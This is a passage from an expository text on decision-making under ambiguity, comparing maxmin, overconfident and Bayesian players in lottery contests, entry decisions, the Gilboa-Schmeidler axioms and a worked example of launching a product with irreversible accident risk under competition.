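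A player can also create ambiguity on purpose. In an example from Hanany and colleagues, a large country wants two small ones to make peace. Peace gives each small country 4 or 5, depending on which of them the large country then favours. If talks fail, the large country can punish one of them, which gets 0 while the other gets 10. With known odds, the small countries' expected payoffs add up to 10 from failure but only 9 from peace, so at least one of them prefers failure. But if the large country hides its intentions, and each small country thinks its own chance of punishment could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, a maxmin player values failure at its worst case, 3, and chooses peace. Hanany and colleagues obtain the same result with smooth players who are averse enough to ambiguity.

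### Fear and overconfidence

We cannot tell from effort alone whether a player fears its rival or underrates that rival. In the lottery contest with a prize of 100, an effort of 16 is the best response both to a rival who spends 64 and to one who spends 4. Suppose the rival spends 9 and the player spends 16. The player may be using maxmin, with a rival who spends 64 as its worst case. It may also be overconfident in Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's sense, overrating its own effort by a factor of 2.25 and so acting as if the rival spent 4.

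An observer could distinguish the two players by offering to buy them out. The maxmin player values the contest at 4 and the overconfident player at 64, so only the maxmin player would accept 30 to leave. If they learned for certain that the rival spends 9, the maxmin player would raise its effort to 21, while the overconfident player would stay at 16 because its mistake is about itself.

The same difference in how players value the contest affects who enters. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that more overconfidence always brings more entrants, even when it raises everyone's effort. In the lottery contest, each of *n* players who overrate themselves by a factor λ expects to gain 100λ²/(λ + *n* − 1)². If each could earn 15 by staying out, two players enter when they judge themselves correctly (λ = 1), and four enter when λ is 2. Those four spend 24 each and actually gain only 1 on average.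 Overrating rivals has the opposite effect, and only one player enters when λ is 0.5.

Overconfident rivals can also drive out a player with correct beliefs. Five players with λ = 3 spend a total of 122 on a prize of 100, and a sixth who foresees this does best to spend nothing. To an observer, this player would look as discouraged as a maxmin player, even though it has no doubts about what its rivals will spend.

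These results depend on what overconfident players get wrong. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris contrast their results with those of an earlier model by Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, in which one of two players underestimates its cost of effort. That player works harder and its rational rival works less, whereas two players who overestimate the effect of their effort both work less.

### The case for planning for the worst

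The strongest theoretical argument for maxmin is that it follows from axioms many people find reasonable. Besides certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that a person can rank all options consistently, that small changes in the odds do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Anyone who rejects the rule must reject at least one of these axioms, and a Bayesian would usually reject uncertainty aversion in its strict form. But the axioms apply to a single choice, and the problems with plans arise over a series of choices.

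*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defends maxmin differently. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set. When the ranking depends on the prior, it is "subjectively rational" to choose the option with the higher minimum expected payoff. In the contest against a rival who spends 9 or 64, any effort below 16 is worse than 16 under every prior, and any effort above 21 is worse than 21. Between 16 and 21 the ranking depends on the prior, and maxmin selects 16. The defence therefore explains why a player might need some rule for choosing within this range, but minimax regret and the smooth model also give efforts within it.

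Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that ambiguity aversion is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds. Someone who bets on an urn that the other party filled should expect an unfavourable mix. They suggest that people carry this habit into experiments where nobody is manipulating anything. In a contest the habit is partly justified, because a rival can choose what A hears about it. But the rival does not become strong in order to hurt A, and every unit of effort it spends is deducted from its own payoff. A therefore has more reason to distrust reports about the rival than to assume that the rival is strong.

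Caution also seems sensible when a loss cannot be undone, because nobody can learn from the mistake, but a Bayesian can be cautious in such cases too. Suppose a developer can launch a product that earns 30 but has a 1 or 4 per cent chance of an accident that costs 1,000. Launching is worth 20 in the first case and −10 in the second, so a Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely values it at 5. If a year of tests would reveal the true chance, and launching a year later would earn 27, waiting is worth 17 in the first case and nothing in the second, when the developer would not launch. That averages 8.5, so the Bayesian waits, as the maxmin player does. They act differently only if waiting reveals nothing about the risk, in which case the Bayesian launches at once and the maxmin player never launches.

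Competition can reverse this, as in Tan's model of shared disaster. If a rival is about to launch the same product and an accident would cost both developers 1,000, the maxmin player launches first. Its worst case is −10 if it launches and −40 if it holds back. Maxmin makes a player cautious about an irreversible loss only when holding back can prevent that loss.
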